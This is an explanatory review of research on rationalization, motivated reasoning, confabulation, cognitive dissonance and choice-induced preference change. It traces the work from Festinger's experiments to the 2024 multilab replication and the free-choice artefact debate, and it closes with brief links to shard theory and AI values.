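# Rationalization, motivated reasoning and the unnoticed revision of values

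## What it would mean to revise a value without noticing

People sometimes change what they say they value, and perhaps what they do value, to fit something they have already done, often without noticing. Psychologists have studied parts of this process since the 1950s under names including cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of having acted against one's own beliefs or desires), self-perception, motivated reasoning and confabulation. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) places rationalization at the heart of most of these topics and ranks it among the best-documented human behaviors. The evidence is extensive but hard to interpret, because many of the experiments measure what people say they value, which can change while their values stay the same. AI safety researchers have recently taken up this work because they want to know how any learning system acquires its values and whether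 it can describe them.

### What could have changed

Suppose Nora values honesty and is selling a car that has overheated twice. A buyer asks whether the engine has ever given trouble. She says no, and he pays £900 more than he would have if she had told the truth. When a friend brings up the sale a week later, Nora says that you owe honesty to people who rely on you, that both sides hold things back in a private car sale, and that honesty never covered such cases. A month earlier, she would have called the same answer from another seller a lie.

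A value, as used here, is any lasting influence on what an agent chooses across many situations, whether or not the agent can describe it. Nora's self-report is what she says about her values, attitudes or reasons. Her self-model is what she believes about her values, and it can differ from both the report and the values. If any of these has changed since the sale and Nora does not recognize the change as a change, she has made an unnoticed revision. Her "never" makes that easy, because she believes there was no change to notice.

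The easiest check is to ask her again later, in private, when she has nothing to defend. If she admits that she lied and wishes she had not, then only her report of the value changed, not the value itself. She was making what she did sound better to her friend, like the person in Cushman's example who claims to have eaten the last cookie so that nobody else would feel awkward about it. *Rationalization as performative pretense*, a philosophical article, suggests by its title that rationalizing in general may be closer to this kind of performance than to belief. Its examples include the person who says they will not get cancer because they only smoke socially.

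But Nora may accept the new principle in private and expect to follow it at her next sale. In that case, her self-model has changed too. Cushman treats cases like this, in which people come to believe their own story, as the hard ones, and he points to gamblers who think a horse is more likely to win once they have bet on it.

Neither answer settles what happened to the value. To find out, somebody has to watch Nora make several choices, because acting on a value is harder on some occasions than on others. In *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, Kaiser and Wilson (2019) argue that the stronger a person's attitude is, the more difficult the actions it can lead them to take. If Nora has always told strangers the truth when it cost her less than about £300, and wavered above that, then a lie that saves her £900 is no sign that she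 values honesty less. If she next lies to a stranger to save £50, her commitment to honesty has weakened.

| What changed | Asked again in private | At a later sale |
|---|---|---|
| The report only | She says she lied and that honesty does cover sales | As truthful as before at the same cost |
| The report and the self-model | She says honesty does not cover sales, and believes it | As truthful as before, perhaps to her own surprise |
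| The value | She may say either | She lies for less money than it once took |

Over time, one of these possibilities can lead to another. If Nora plans by her new self-model and answers the next few buyers accordingly, lying may become her usual way of selling, and her value will then have changed to match what she believes about herself.

It is also possible that she is right. Perhaps honesty never did govern her dealings with strangers over money, and she learned this from the sale. In that case, her self-model became more accurate and the value did not change at all. Evidence either way includes her past conduct, such as whether she mentioned the damp when she let her flat, and how she judged other people before she had anything at stake.

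Ludwin-Peery and Tingley studied such judgements in *Ethical Situations and Their Effects on Judgments of Punishment*. Participants did a simple number-matching task for money. Some could cheat by taking more than they had earned, while the others could not. Everyone then read short accounts of questionable conduct by politicians and rated how wrong it was and how much punishment it deserved. The group that could cheat was significantly less punitive. Because this group included everyone who had the chance to cheat, whether or not they took it, the result does not merely show that cheaters are lenient people. The finding fits Nora's story, but it is evidence about what participants reported. They may have softened their standards, or they may have felt that they were in no position to judge. Ratings of politicians also cannot show whether anyone would have cheated more readily the next time.

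### Rationalization, motivated reasoning and confabulation

A person rationalizes an act by constructing reasons afterwards that make it look like the product of their beliefs and values. Cushman describes this as rational action in reverse, because the person starts from the act and works out which beliefs and desires would have made it sensible, rather than using their beliefs and desires to decide what to do. Nora's remark that both sides hold things back is a rationalization if, as seems likely, she had no such thought when the buyer asked his question.

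Philosophers often require more than this order of events. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, require a distorting factor, which makes a person favour a conclusion without being good evidence for it and then biases the search for justifications. Their everyday example is close to Nora's. A news-seller who owes Dana $1 in change gives her a $20 bill. She notices, keeps it, and tells herself that he should learn to count, that his papers were wet last week, and that everybody does the same. They also require the person to accept the justification, at least weakly and for a while, so a story that Nora knew to be false would not qualify.

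Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two diagnostic questions, and both apply to the car sale. The first is whether Nora would have kept her conclusion if her justification, that both sides hold things back, had been unavailable. She probably would have, and would have said instead that the buyer could have paid for an inspection. The second is whether she would have found her reasons good enough if she had not wanted the conclusion. She probably would not have, given what she would have said of another seller. Schwitzgebel and Ellis do not treat the answers as proof. A rationalizer sometimes hits on a sound argument that would have convinced her anyway, so showing that Nora rationalized does not show that her new principle is false.

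In motivated reasoning, the conclusion a person wants steers how they search for evidence and weigh it. This can begin before they have done anything that needs excusing. Imagine that Nora, the night before the sale, reads up on what private sellers have to disclose, skips two pages that say "known faults", finds a forum post that says "buyer beware", and stops looking. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people who reason this way are not free to believe whatever they like, because they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer and give up the conclusion if they cannot. If the fault had been failing brakes rather than a hot engine, Nora might well have been unable to build such a case.

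According to Kunda, the reasoner doesn't realize that her goal led her to consult only part of what she knows. With a different goal, she might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from earlier work. This illusion explains much of how a revision can pass unnoticed, because to Nora it seems that she looked into the matter and reached a view.

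Research gives some reason to expect that the values people care about most are the least protected against unnoticed revision. In their review, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) judge that the most likely predictor of motivated reasoning is how central the challenged attitude or value is to a person's idea of herself, though they note that something similar appears in abstract learning tasks that hardly involve the self. Because Nora cares about honesty, she needs an argument to explain away a lie that someone indifferent to honesty could simply admit. Hutmacher and colleagues also discuss a distinction between surface attitudes, which are specific and stated, and the broader commitments and identities at their root. Applied to Nora, this distinction suggests that the damage is hard to see because she can keep saying "I am an honest person"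 while believing that fewer occasions call for honesty.

Confabulation needs no such motive. It is a sincere explanation of one's own choice or judgement that is false or has no grounds. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) distinguishes it from lying, because confabulators believe what they say. She also distinguishes it from a general failure of self-knowledge, because they usually know what they chose but not what caused the choice. Suppose Nora said no because she was tired and it was the shortest answer. When asked why, she replies that she thought the buyer was a dealer. She is filling a gap in her knowledge with a plausible reason. Such an explanation could be true by accident, so Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounds rather than by falsehood.

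Bortolotti thinks the main problem comes afterward, because people who offer an ungrounded explanation often go on to adopt further beliefs that fit it. Nora may conclude that she has an eye for dealers, or that she is only ever hard on professionals. The answer she made up for a curious friend has then become part of her self-model.

Rationalization, motivated reasoning and confabulation mix in practice and can all occur in one conversation, but they have different requirements. Rationalization requires an earlier act. Motivated reasoning requires a conclusion the reasoner wants to reach, which need not concern anything she has done. Confabulation requires only that a person doesn't know why she did something and gives an explanation anyway.

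### The feeling of having been honest

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy, a measure or signal that stands in for what matters, to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. For example, when a school drills its pupils for an exam, their marks can rise without their learning more.

Nora cannot inspect her own honesty directly, so she relies on her sense of being an honest person and her ability to defend what she did to herself and others. These are usually fair guides, because the obvious way to keep them is to tell the truth. After the sale, she has an easier way. She can redefine honesty so that her lie doesn't violate it, which restores her good opinion of herself but leaves the buyer with the bad engine. This looks like Goodhart's law operating within one person, but it may not be, partly because the law has several varieties and partly because Nora may not be optimizing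 anything. She may be making a reasonable guess about her values from what she just did.

### Values as learned influences

How easily a value could shift in this way depends on what values are. Shard theory, which the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, says that values are learned influences on decisions, called shards, each of which becomes active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. Repeated often enough, this creates a lasting pull towards friendship that is active when friends are around. *Shard Theory*, an overview from August 2022, describes an adult's behaviour as the outcome of bargaining among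 many shards, some of which may steer the person away from experiences that would strengthen rival shards.

If that is right, Nora's "never" could be close to literally true, because she may have learned honesty among friends and family, and it may have little influence on her when she faces a stranger with cash. The theory also allows the value to change without any reasoning, since the £900 is itself a reward and should strengthen whatever thoughts came just before it. What she tells her friend a week later would then be commentary on a change that was already under way, or on no change at all. Pope puts limited trust in such commentary. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said that a person who looks inward sees the product of learning at one moment, not the process that produced it. He still considers introspective answers evidence about how a mind works,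 but doesn't think they should be taken at face value.

Pope gave two reasons for studying how people form their values in order to understand AI. The modest one is that anybody who wants an AI system to respect human values should know what they are and how they change. The bolder one is that the safest way to give an AI such values may be to reproduce the process that forms them in people. He compared this to copying a painting by painting it again instead of photographing it. A photograph captures every measurable detail of the image, but a second painting may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint, which nobody had thought to measure. Pope thinks the aspects of human values that nobody has thought of are the dangerous ones to leave out.

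The bolder reason depends on how alike brains and trained networks are. Pope's evidence is that both learn mostly by predicting what comes next and, to a lesser extent, from reward. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that twins raised apart share many preferences, which is odd if people learn their values from experience. Pope replied that he expects genes to account for about half of the variation in most traits, but that they act mainly by setting what a person finds rewarding, and experience does the rest. This answer is coherent, though he conceded that the route from genes to behaviour is hard to trace for something like religiosity. The 2022 overview says that the programme as a whole will probably not pan out. Still, the programme's picture of what a value might be usefully separates a value's influence on choice from anything the agent says or believes about it.

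Once those are distinguished, do people defeat their own values by optimizing a stand-in for them, such as the feeling of having been honest or the ability to justify what they did? And what would the answer mean for agents, human or artificial, that report on their values, reflect on them and act on what they find?

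## Attitude change after acting against one's own view

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist introduced in 1957, oddly implies that the less Nora gained by lying, the more her opinion of the lie should have improved. Psychologists tested versions of this idea for decades, mostly in small experiments. In 2024, a very large experiment failed to find the effect on which much of that work relied.

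### Festinger's theory

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) considers a person who privately believes one thing and, under some pressure, says the opposite in public. What she believes and what she said are now two cognitions, or pieces of knowledge, that do not fit together. Festinger called this misfit dissonance and thought it uncomfortable enough that people try to get rid of it.

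Other things she knows, such as the money she received or the threat she faced, do fit with what she said. Festinger and Carlsmith called these consonant cognitions. If D is the sum of the dissonant cognitions and C the sum of the consonant ones, the total dissonance depends on D / (D + C). To use invented numbers, if D is 4, a small payment that makes C 1 gives a ratio of 0.8, while a large one that makes C 12 gives 0.25. Nobody can measure D or C on such a scale, so the formula gives only the direction of the effect.

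She can reduce the ratio in several ways. She cannot take back what she said, but she could persuade herself that her statement served an important purpose or that the payment was worth more than it was, though the second is hard with a dollar bill. Often the easiest way is to change her private opinion, because that takes no money and nobody else needs to know. Her opinion should change most when the pressure was only just enough to make her speak.

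This is why the theory predicts that Nora will revise her view less after lying for £900 than after lying for £20. Shard theory's account of reinforcement suggests the opposite, although it is more about what she will do next time than how she views what she did.

### One dollar and twenty dollars

Festinger and Carlsmith recruited 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then claimed that the study compared people who had heard in advance that the tasks were fun with people who had heard nothing. He said that the assistant who normally told people the tasks were fun had not turned up, and offered the student $1 or $20 to do it instead. A woman who worked for the researchers posed as the next participant and objected that a friend had found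 the experiment boring. Most students assured her that it was interesting. A control group did the tasks but did not have to praise them.

Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group a student was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). The interviewer presented this as part of the psychology department's review of its experiments, so that students would feel free to be frank. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group and −0.05 in the $20 group. In the $1 group it was +1.35, significantly higher than in either of the others.

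A rival explanation was that the $1 students had persuaded themselves by arguing harder. To check, the researchers secretly taped the conversations and had two people rate them without knowing how much each student had been paid. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every rating, including persuasiveness. This counts against the rival explanation, at least for arguments the students made aloud.

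The study's weak point is its small groups, which had 20 students each after the researchers discarded 11 people. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group, including two who told the woman that the experiment was boring and one who demanded her phone number so that he could explain. Students who balk at saying something false are probably also the least likely to come to believe it, so dropping more of them from the $1 group may have exaggerated the result.

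### Why choice became the test

Later researchers mostly stopped varying the payment and instead varied how free people felt to refuse, a design called the induced-compliance paradigm. In *Dissonance Arousal*, Croyle and Cooper (1983) describe a typical experiment with 30 male Princeton students who had all opposed a campus alcohol ban in a survey one to three weeks earlier. Ten had to write forceful arguments for the ban. Another ten wrote the same kind of essay, but the experimenter first reminded them that it was completely up to them and gave them a form stating that they would get their $2.50 either way. The remaining ten wrote freely against the ban.

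On a 31-point scale, students who had freely argued for the ban moved 7.2 points towards it, while those who had simply been told to moved 2.5 points. The students who argued for their own side became 2.4 points more opposed.

The comparison between free and instructed writers is the critical one because both groups do the same writing. If people change their minds because they have thought up arguments that were new to them, both groups should change equally. What differs is the excuse. An instructed writer can put the essay down to the experimenter, while a free writer has to explain to herself why she agreed. If free writers move further, the arguments alone cannot be the reason. Comparing essay writers with people who wrote about something else is much less informative, since dissonance and plain persuasion both predict a difference there. (Even the critical comparison does not isolate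 dissonance from Daryl Bem's rival theory, on which people infer their attitudes from what they freely do.)

To get direct evidence of the discomfort, Croyle and Cooper repeated the procedure in a second experiment with electrodes on the students' fingers. After writing, the students who had freely argued for the ban showed more of the brief rises in skin conductance that accompany emotional stress, about 8 in three minutes compared with about 5 in the other groups. But their attitudes did not change. Croyle and Cooper suggested that the students had blamed their tension on the recording equipment and so had no need to change their minds.

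*Dissonance and the pill* (Zanna and Cooper, 1974) provides some precedent for this. Zanna and Cooper gave pills to 77 first-year students before they wrote their essays. Among students who expected no side effects, those who were free to choose whether to write changed their attitudes more than those told to write, as usual. Among students who expected the pill to make them tense, the difference almost vanished. Croyle and Cooper, however, did not ask their students what they thought was making them tense. They found attitude change in one experiment, where they did not measure arousal, and arousal without attitude change in the other, and they counted both results as support for the theory.

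### The 2024 replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) modeled *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* on Croyle and Cooper's first experiment. A journal approved the design and main analyses before the 39 labs, in 19 countries, collected any data. The labs recruited 4,898 students, and all but two labs surveyed their students' attitudes at least a week before the experiment.

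In most labs, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments. Some were told to write only in favour of the rise. Others were given the same task but were reminded that they could refuse, and they had to agree aloud and sign a form. A control group, also free to refuse, proposed other issues for future committees to look into. The researchers preferred this neutral essay to Croyle and Cooper's control, in which students argued for their own side, because arguing for a view one already holds can strengthen it. Everyone had up to five minutes to write and then rated the proposed rise.

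The researchers excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose or did not expect to be at the same university the following year, as well as disrupted sessions. They also dropped one lab with very high attrition and one lab's faulty control group. That left 3,822 people for the main comparison. The researchers kept students who had defied the essay instructions, because excluding them tends to remove the people with the firmest views.

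| Average rating | Free to refuse, argued for the rise | Instructed, argued for the rise | Free to refuse, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the rise afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

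Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. The difference between free and instructed writers was d = −0.03 for support afterwards (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04) and d = 0.02 for change since the survey (−0.07 to 0.11). The equivalent figure in Croyle and Cooper's experiment was 2.40. Vaidis and colleagues had planned their study to detect an effect as small as 0.20, and both of their confidence intervals exclude an effect of that size.

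Free writers, who had argued for the rise, supported it more afterwards than students who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34) and had moved further since the survey (d = 0.31, interval 0.22 to 0.41). Both results held when Vaidis and colleagues removed students who had not followed the instructions. The first also held when they averaged four attitude questions instead of using one. The results did not differ significantly between labs.

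The shift was small, though. Essay writers moved by a full point, but the control group also moved by half a point, perhaps because opinions that start near the bottom of a scale have little room to fall. Writing the essay therefore accounts for about half a point out of nine, and the average writer remained firmly against the rise.

The students' feelings fit the theory only in part. Those who argued for the rise felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those who wrote the neutral essay, as Festinger would have expected. But if discomfort pushes people to change their minds, adjusting for it statistically should shrink the attitude gap between the two groups. Adjusting for the discomfort ratings instead widened the gap from 0.46 points to 0.51, and adjusting for the conflict ratings widened it to 0.63. Among free writers, the more uncomfortable a student had felt, the less she supported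 the rise.

This is a problem for the theory but doesn't refute it. The researchers asked about feelings after asking about attitudes, and people who have already resolved a conflict may remember it as milder. In *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018) had predicted that people with stronger negative emotions would show less attitude change.

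### The dispute over perceived choice

Critics of the replication focused on the instructed group, whose members rated their freedom to decline at 4.44, near the middle of the scale. In a 2024 commentary, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argued that people who feel moderately free will also feel dissonance. If so, the experiment compared two groups that both had dissonance to resolve. The instructed group may have felt moderately free because modern consent procedures remind every participant that taking part is voluntary, a reminder that was less common in the 1980s.

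*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) is the replication team's reply. The team gathered 61 earlier studies that reported perceived choice and agreed that their own instructed group had felt freer than most of the low-choice groups in those studies. But in nine of the studies the low-choice group had felt even freer, and researchers had interpreted all nine as support for dissonance theory. The team added that dissonance researchers have never agreed on how unfree a person must feel before dissonance disappears, or on whether there is a threshold at all.

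Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, sorted the same students by how free they said they had felt, rather than by the groups the labs had assigned them to. Among those who had argued for the rise, only students who reported high freedom had brought their attitudes into line with their essays. Pauer and colleagues concluded that the feeling of choice does matter, even if the standard procedure no longer produces it reliably.

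Sleegers and colleagues replied that the critics found this correlation after the fact and that it has other possible explanations. A student who hates the idea of higher fees may feel pressured by the task and also be hard to persuade, without either causing the other. They also pointed out that the correlation was reversed in the control group, which dissonance theory does not explain.

The experiment itself gives another reason for doubt. Reminding students that they could refuse raised their sense of freedom by two points on average but did not affect their attitudes. If attitude change increased fairly steadily with the feeling of freedom, a difference of that size should have had a visible effect. A defender can still say that nearly everyone in both groups felt free enough for their attitudes to change, but the instructed students' ratings varied widely, and many of them must have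 felt that they had little choice.

A more speculative objection came from Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, who suggested that students had blamed their tension on the COVID-19 pandemic, much as Croyle and Cooper's students had supposedly blamed the electrodes. Sleegers and colleagues replied that this should also have eliminated the difference between essay writers and the control group. But the difference would have remained if the students' own arguments, rather than dissonance, had changed their attitudes. Sleegers and colleagues make a stronger point when they complain more generally that a theorist can explain almost any failure to find attitude change, because people can supposedly relieve dissonance by blaming something else for it or by deciding that the issue is trivial.

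The best argument for believing the replication over the earlier studies is that the earlier evidence is weak. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 studies in which people wrote essays against their own views and the researchers varied how much choice they had about it. The median study had 13.5 people per group, and none had specified its analyses in advance. A study needs 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology (d = 0.43), and none of the 104 had that many.

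With only 13 or 14 people per group, a study has about a one in five chance of detecting the effect, and a difference must be roughly d = 0.8 to be statistically significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects from such studies will be large whatever the true size. A 2011 meta-analysis put the average effect in induced-compliance experiments at 0.81, and a 2014 one put it at 0.51. A hundred small studies are therefore much weaker support for the choice effect than they appear to be, though this does not prove that the effect was never real.

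### What survives

People who argue for a view they reject later report a slightly more favourable attitude to it. Researchers disagree about why. Sleegers said in the Association for Psychological Science's news summary, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, that this shift tends to support the core of cognitive dissonance theory, which in Festinger's original version was about inconsistency rather than choice. Vaidis and colleagues also note that self-persuasion does not require discomfort, whereas their essay writers did feel some.

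But writing an essay can be unpleasant without that changing anyone's mind, and the analysis of feelings found no evidence that it did. Self-persuasion needs fewer assumptions and is older than dissonance theory. In the 1950s, Janis and King found that people who improvised a speech against their own opinion shifted more than people who read out a prepared one, and explained this by the new arguments the speakers had thought up. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same task to people who have no view on the subject. These people would have no view to contradict, so if they moved as far as the others, dissonance would not be needed to explain the change.

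Follow-up work has not yet settled the matter. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a registered plan with no results yet, proposes to reanalyse the replication data to see whether the effects are stronger in individualistic countries and in people who think of themselves as independent of others. This could show where to look for a choice effect, but it cannot fix the problem with the low-choice condition. In the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, including Vaidis, recommend moving to other methods, such as studying people who care about animals and eat meat. That approach was recently replicated successfully in a registered study. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports the choice effect in GPT-4o, a language model.

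All of these experiments measure self-reports. To encourage honest answers, Festinger and Carlsmith used a separate interviewer, and Croyle and Cooper had students seal their answers in an envelope addressed to a committee. These precautions make it more likely, but not certain, that a changed report reflects a changed self-model. The experiments also don't show whether the students noticed any change, because none of the three main ones asked them to recall what they had thought before.

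The experiments provide much less evidence about values. An opinion on tuition fees is narrower than a value, and the researchers recorded it within minutes of the essay and did not observe later behavior. Festinger and Carlsmith came closest to measuring later behavior by asking students whether they would take part in a similar experiment. The $1 group was the most willing, but the difference was not statistically significant, and nobody offered the students a second session to see whether they would accept.

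## Whether choosing changes preferences

In the spool and essay experiments, researchers asked people to say something they did not believe. Dissonance theory also applies to choosing between two things one likes about equally. A person who chooses one must accept its faults and give up the other's good points, and can ease that discomfort by valuing the chosen one more and the rejected one less. The psychologist Jack Brehm reported this pattern in 1956, and dozens of later studies found it too. Since 2008, however, critics have argued that his procedure can produce the pattern in people whose preferences never change.

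### Brehm's procedure

In Brehm's free-choice procedure, participants first rate or rank a set of items, such as art prints, snacks or holiday destinations. The experimenter then picks two items that a participant rated about the same and asks which she would rather have. Finally, the participant rates all the items again. The spread is how far the chosen item has risen plus how far the rejected one has fallen. A participant who first gave two prints 5 each, and later gives 6 to the one she chose and 4.5 to the other, has a spread of 1.5.

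Average spreads are usually positive and tend to be larger after close choices than after easy ones. Dissonance theory explains both, since someone who picks a print she loves over one she dislikes has little to regret.

### How a spread can appear when nothing has changed

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen gave another explanation, that ratings are imprecise and a choice reveals something about a person's taste that her first ratings missed.

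Suppose Nora rates two posters, a harbour and a forest, at 5 each. She actually likes the harbour at 6 and the forest at 4, but she rated them quickly and was one point off each time. When she is offered a choice between them, she takes the harbour because she likes it better. When she rates them again, her errors average out and she gives 6 and 4. The chosen poster has risen by one point and the rejected poster has fallen by one, so her spread is 2, even though her preferences did not change.

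These errors do not cancel out across people. Somebody with the opposite taste would take the forest, and her spread would also be +2, because researchers always count from the chosen item. Careless choices make the spread smaller. If Nora would take the harbour only 80% of the time, her expected spread is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2. In general, when two items start with equal ratings and the errors are independent, the expected spread is g(2p − 1), where g is the true gap in liking and p is the chance that the person chooses the item she likes better. It is zero only if there is no true gap or the choice has nothing to do with her taste.

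Chen and Risen found the same mistake in a study of four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom. Each child chose between two of three items the child had rated equally, say A over B, and then chose between B and C. Children took B only 37% of the time. Egan and colleagues compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less. But a child who prefers A to B must rank the three as ABC, ACB or CAB, and C ranks above B in two of those orders. Children with fixed tastes should therefore take B about a third of the time, which is close to the observed 37%.

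Close choices can produce a larger spread than easy ones even when preferences stay the same, so this difference does not show that choosing changes preferences. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated thousands of experiments on imaginary people with fixed preferences. Close choices produced a clear spread and easy ones almost none, as dissonance theory predicts. An easy choice adds little information because the first ratings have already shown which item the person prefers.

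### A control group that chooses last

Chen and Risen's remedy was a control group that rates the items twice before choosing. This group's choices reveal its members' tastes just as well, so researchers can calculate a spread in the same way. But the choice comes after both ratings and cannot have changed them, so any spread in this group is an artefact of the measurement method. Subtracting it from the spread of people who chose between their two ratings leaves the effect of choosing. Nora would have a spread of 2 in either group, so the subtraction would correctly give zero.

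In Chen and Risen's first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints and chose between the two they had placed seventh and ninth. The control group's spread was slightly smaller than the other group's, but the difference was not significant. But each student made 12 choices for the sake of one poster, so perhaps no single choice mattered enough to need justifying. In a second experiment, 100 students expected to receive the print they picked, and the difference just missed significance (p = 0.06). Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, made the same comparison with 123 people and 108 sweet snacks and found a clear difference.

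| Experiment | Spread if the choice came between the ratings | Spread if the choice came last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art prints, 12 choices for one poster (places in a ranking) | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| Art prints, certain to receive the chosen one (places in a ranking) | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Sweet snacks (rating points) | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

In these experiments, the artefact accounts for roughly half of the usual spread or more.

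Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the artefact always makes the spread positive. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), showed that this proof is incorrect as stated. It assumes that if a person's preferences are stable, the gap between her second ratings will on average equal the gap between her first. But a wide first gap is often partly due to chance. Suppose Nora rates the harbour 7 and the forest 4, when her true ratings are 6 and 5. She will probably choose the harbour, and her next ratings will average 6 and 5, so the gap shrinks from 3 to 1 and her spread is −2. Alós-Ferrer and Shi built a model that satisfies all of Chen and Risen's assumptions and still produces negative spreads on average for some pairs with unequal ratings. They also proved that the artefact is positive whenever the first ratings are equal, so the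 example of the two posters at 5 still holds.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the procedure is flawed, but they think the older studies, taken together, are still informative. If the artefact can be positive or negative, they argue, it should have produced a fair number of negative spreads, unless researchers left those unpublished. But experimenters usually pick pairs with close ratings, where the artefact tends to be positive. All three control groups in the table had positive spreads, so experimenters have measured the bias even though the proof contains an error.

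### Tests that avoid the artefact

Another solution is to make the choice uninformative, so that p is one half and the artefact disappears. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, did this by deceiving their participants. After rating holiday destinations, participants believed they were choosing between pairs of them that flashed up too briefly to see. The screen actually showed nonsense strings of letters for two milliseconds, and the experimenters had fixed in advance which destination each person would seem to have picked. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice for them. The effect was weak, though. Izuma and Murayama point out that it is significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction.

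In 2012, Sharot and other colleagues reported that choosing could still affect ratings three years later. Their study used ordinary choices and a control condition in which people chose last, three years after their first ratings. Izuma and Murayama doubt that this control is fair, because people may choose more or less carefully after so long. They add that the study did not report a significant difference between the two conditions at three years. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* found no difference in ratings of faces after only two weeks, though its experimenters had misled people about their choices. The evidence that a single choice alters a preference for years is therefore thin.

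The evidence for a short-term effect is better. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all of which corrected for the artefact. The average effect was d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence that publication bias explained it. Izuma and Murayama had earlier pooled four corrected studies and found an effect of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in a meta-analysis of older work. Correcting for the artefact therefore removes at least a third of the apparent effect, but not all of it.

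The studies in the larger analysis averaged about 51 participants, and the history of the essay experiments shows that even many small studies taken together can be badly misleading. However, free-choice studies often collect dozens of ratings from each person, so they can manage with fewer participants. Some evidence also suggests that the change goes beyond what people report. Using a proper control, Izuma and colleagues found that choosing changed both people's ratings and activity in the striatum, a brain region that responds to reward (*Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change*, 2010).

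A much larger experiment, reported in *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), found no effect. It used lotteries with small cash prizes, and a journal evaluated the plan before data collection began. In each of eight first choices, one lottery was plainly better than the other. A typical target lottery paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants saw it next to a copy with a top prize of £4.50, and so chose it. Others saw it next to a copy with a top prize of £4.90, and so rejected it. Participants were assigned to the copies at random, so whether they chose or rejected the target did not depend on their taste for risk. Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery that involved a real trade-off, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise. Participants were paid according to one of their 16 choices, picked at random.

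Alós-Ferrer and Granic analysed the 586 people who had taken the better lottery all eight times. On average, those who had chosen the targets picked them in 6.05 of the eight later choices, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them and 6.06 for a separate group who had never seen them. Even when the target and the new lottery were close in appeal, having already chosen the target made a difference of at most three percentage points.

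Several features of the design could explain why this result differs from the meta-analysis. A lottery's prizes and odds are stated, whereas people given the name of a holiday destination have to imagine much of what it would be like. Alós-Ferrer and Granic measured later choices with money at stake, while most other researchers measured ratings. Probably most important, taking £4.70 over £4.50 involves no trade-off, so there is nothing to regret or think through. The result is good evidence that merely choosing something does not make people choose it again, at least with money, but it does not show what happens after a hard choice.

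It is harder to reconcile with the blind-choice study, in which people also had no trade-off to consider. Sharot's participants may have taken their supposed choice as a sign of a hidden preference, while people choosing between lotteries knew exactly why they had picked the one that paid more. This would fit the finding, which Nakamura and Kawabata (2013) emphasise in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, that the blind-choice effect appeared only when people believed the choice was their own.

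### Revaluation during the decision

According to dissonance theory, preferences change after the choice, when people have something to justify. Lee and Daunizeau suggest that much of the change happens earlier, and that people may simply be "choosing what they have come to like". On their account, people start with only a rough idea of how much they like each option. When two options seem close, they think harder, notice things they had overlooked and revise their estimates until they feel confident enough to choose. Their second ratings then reflect these revised estimates.

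If people revise their estimates in order to decide, as this account holds, they should revise more when they were unsure of their first ratings, and large revisions should go with confident choices. If they revise to ease their doubts about a choice, the largest revisions should follow the least confident choices. Lee and Daunizeau found the first pattern. However, in their data the link between confidence and spread was about three-quarters as strong in the control group, which chose last. Most of the link therefore cannot be an effect of deciding, which weakens their evidence.

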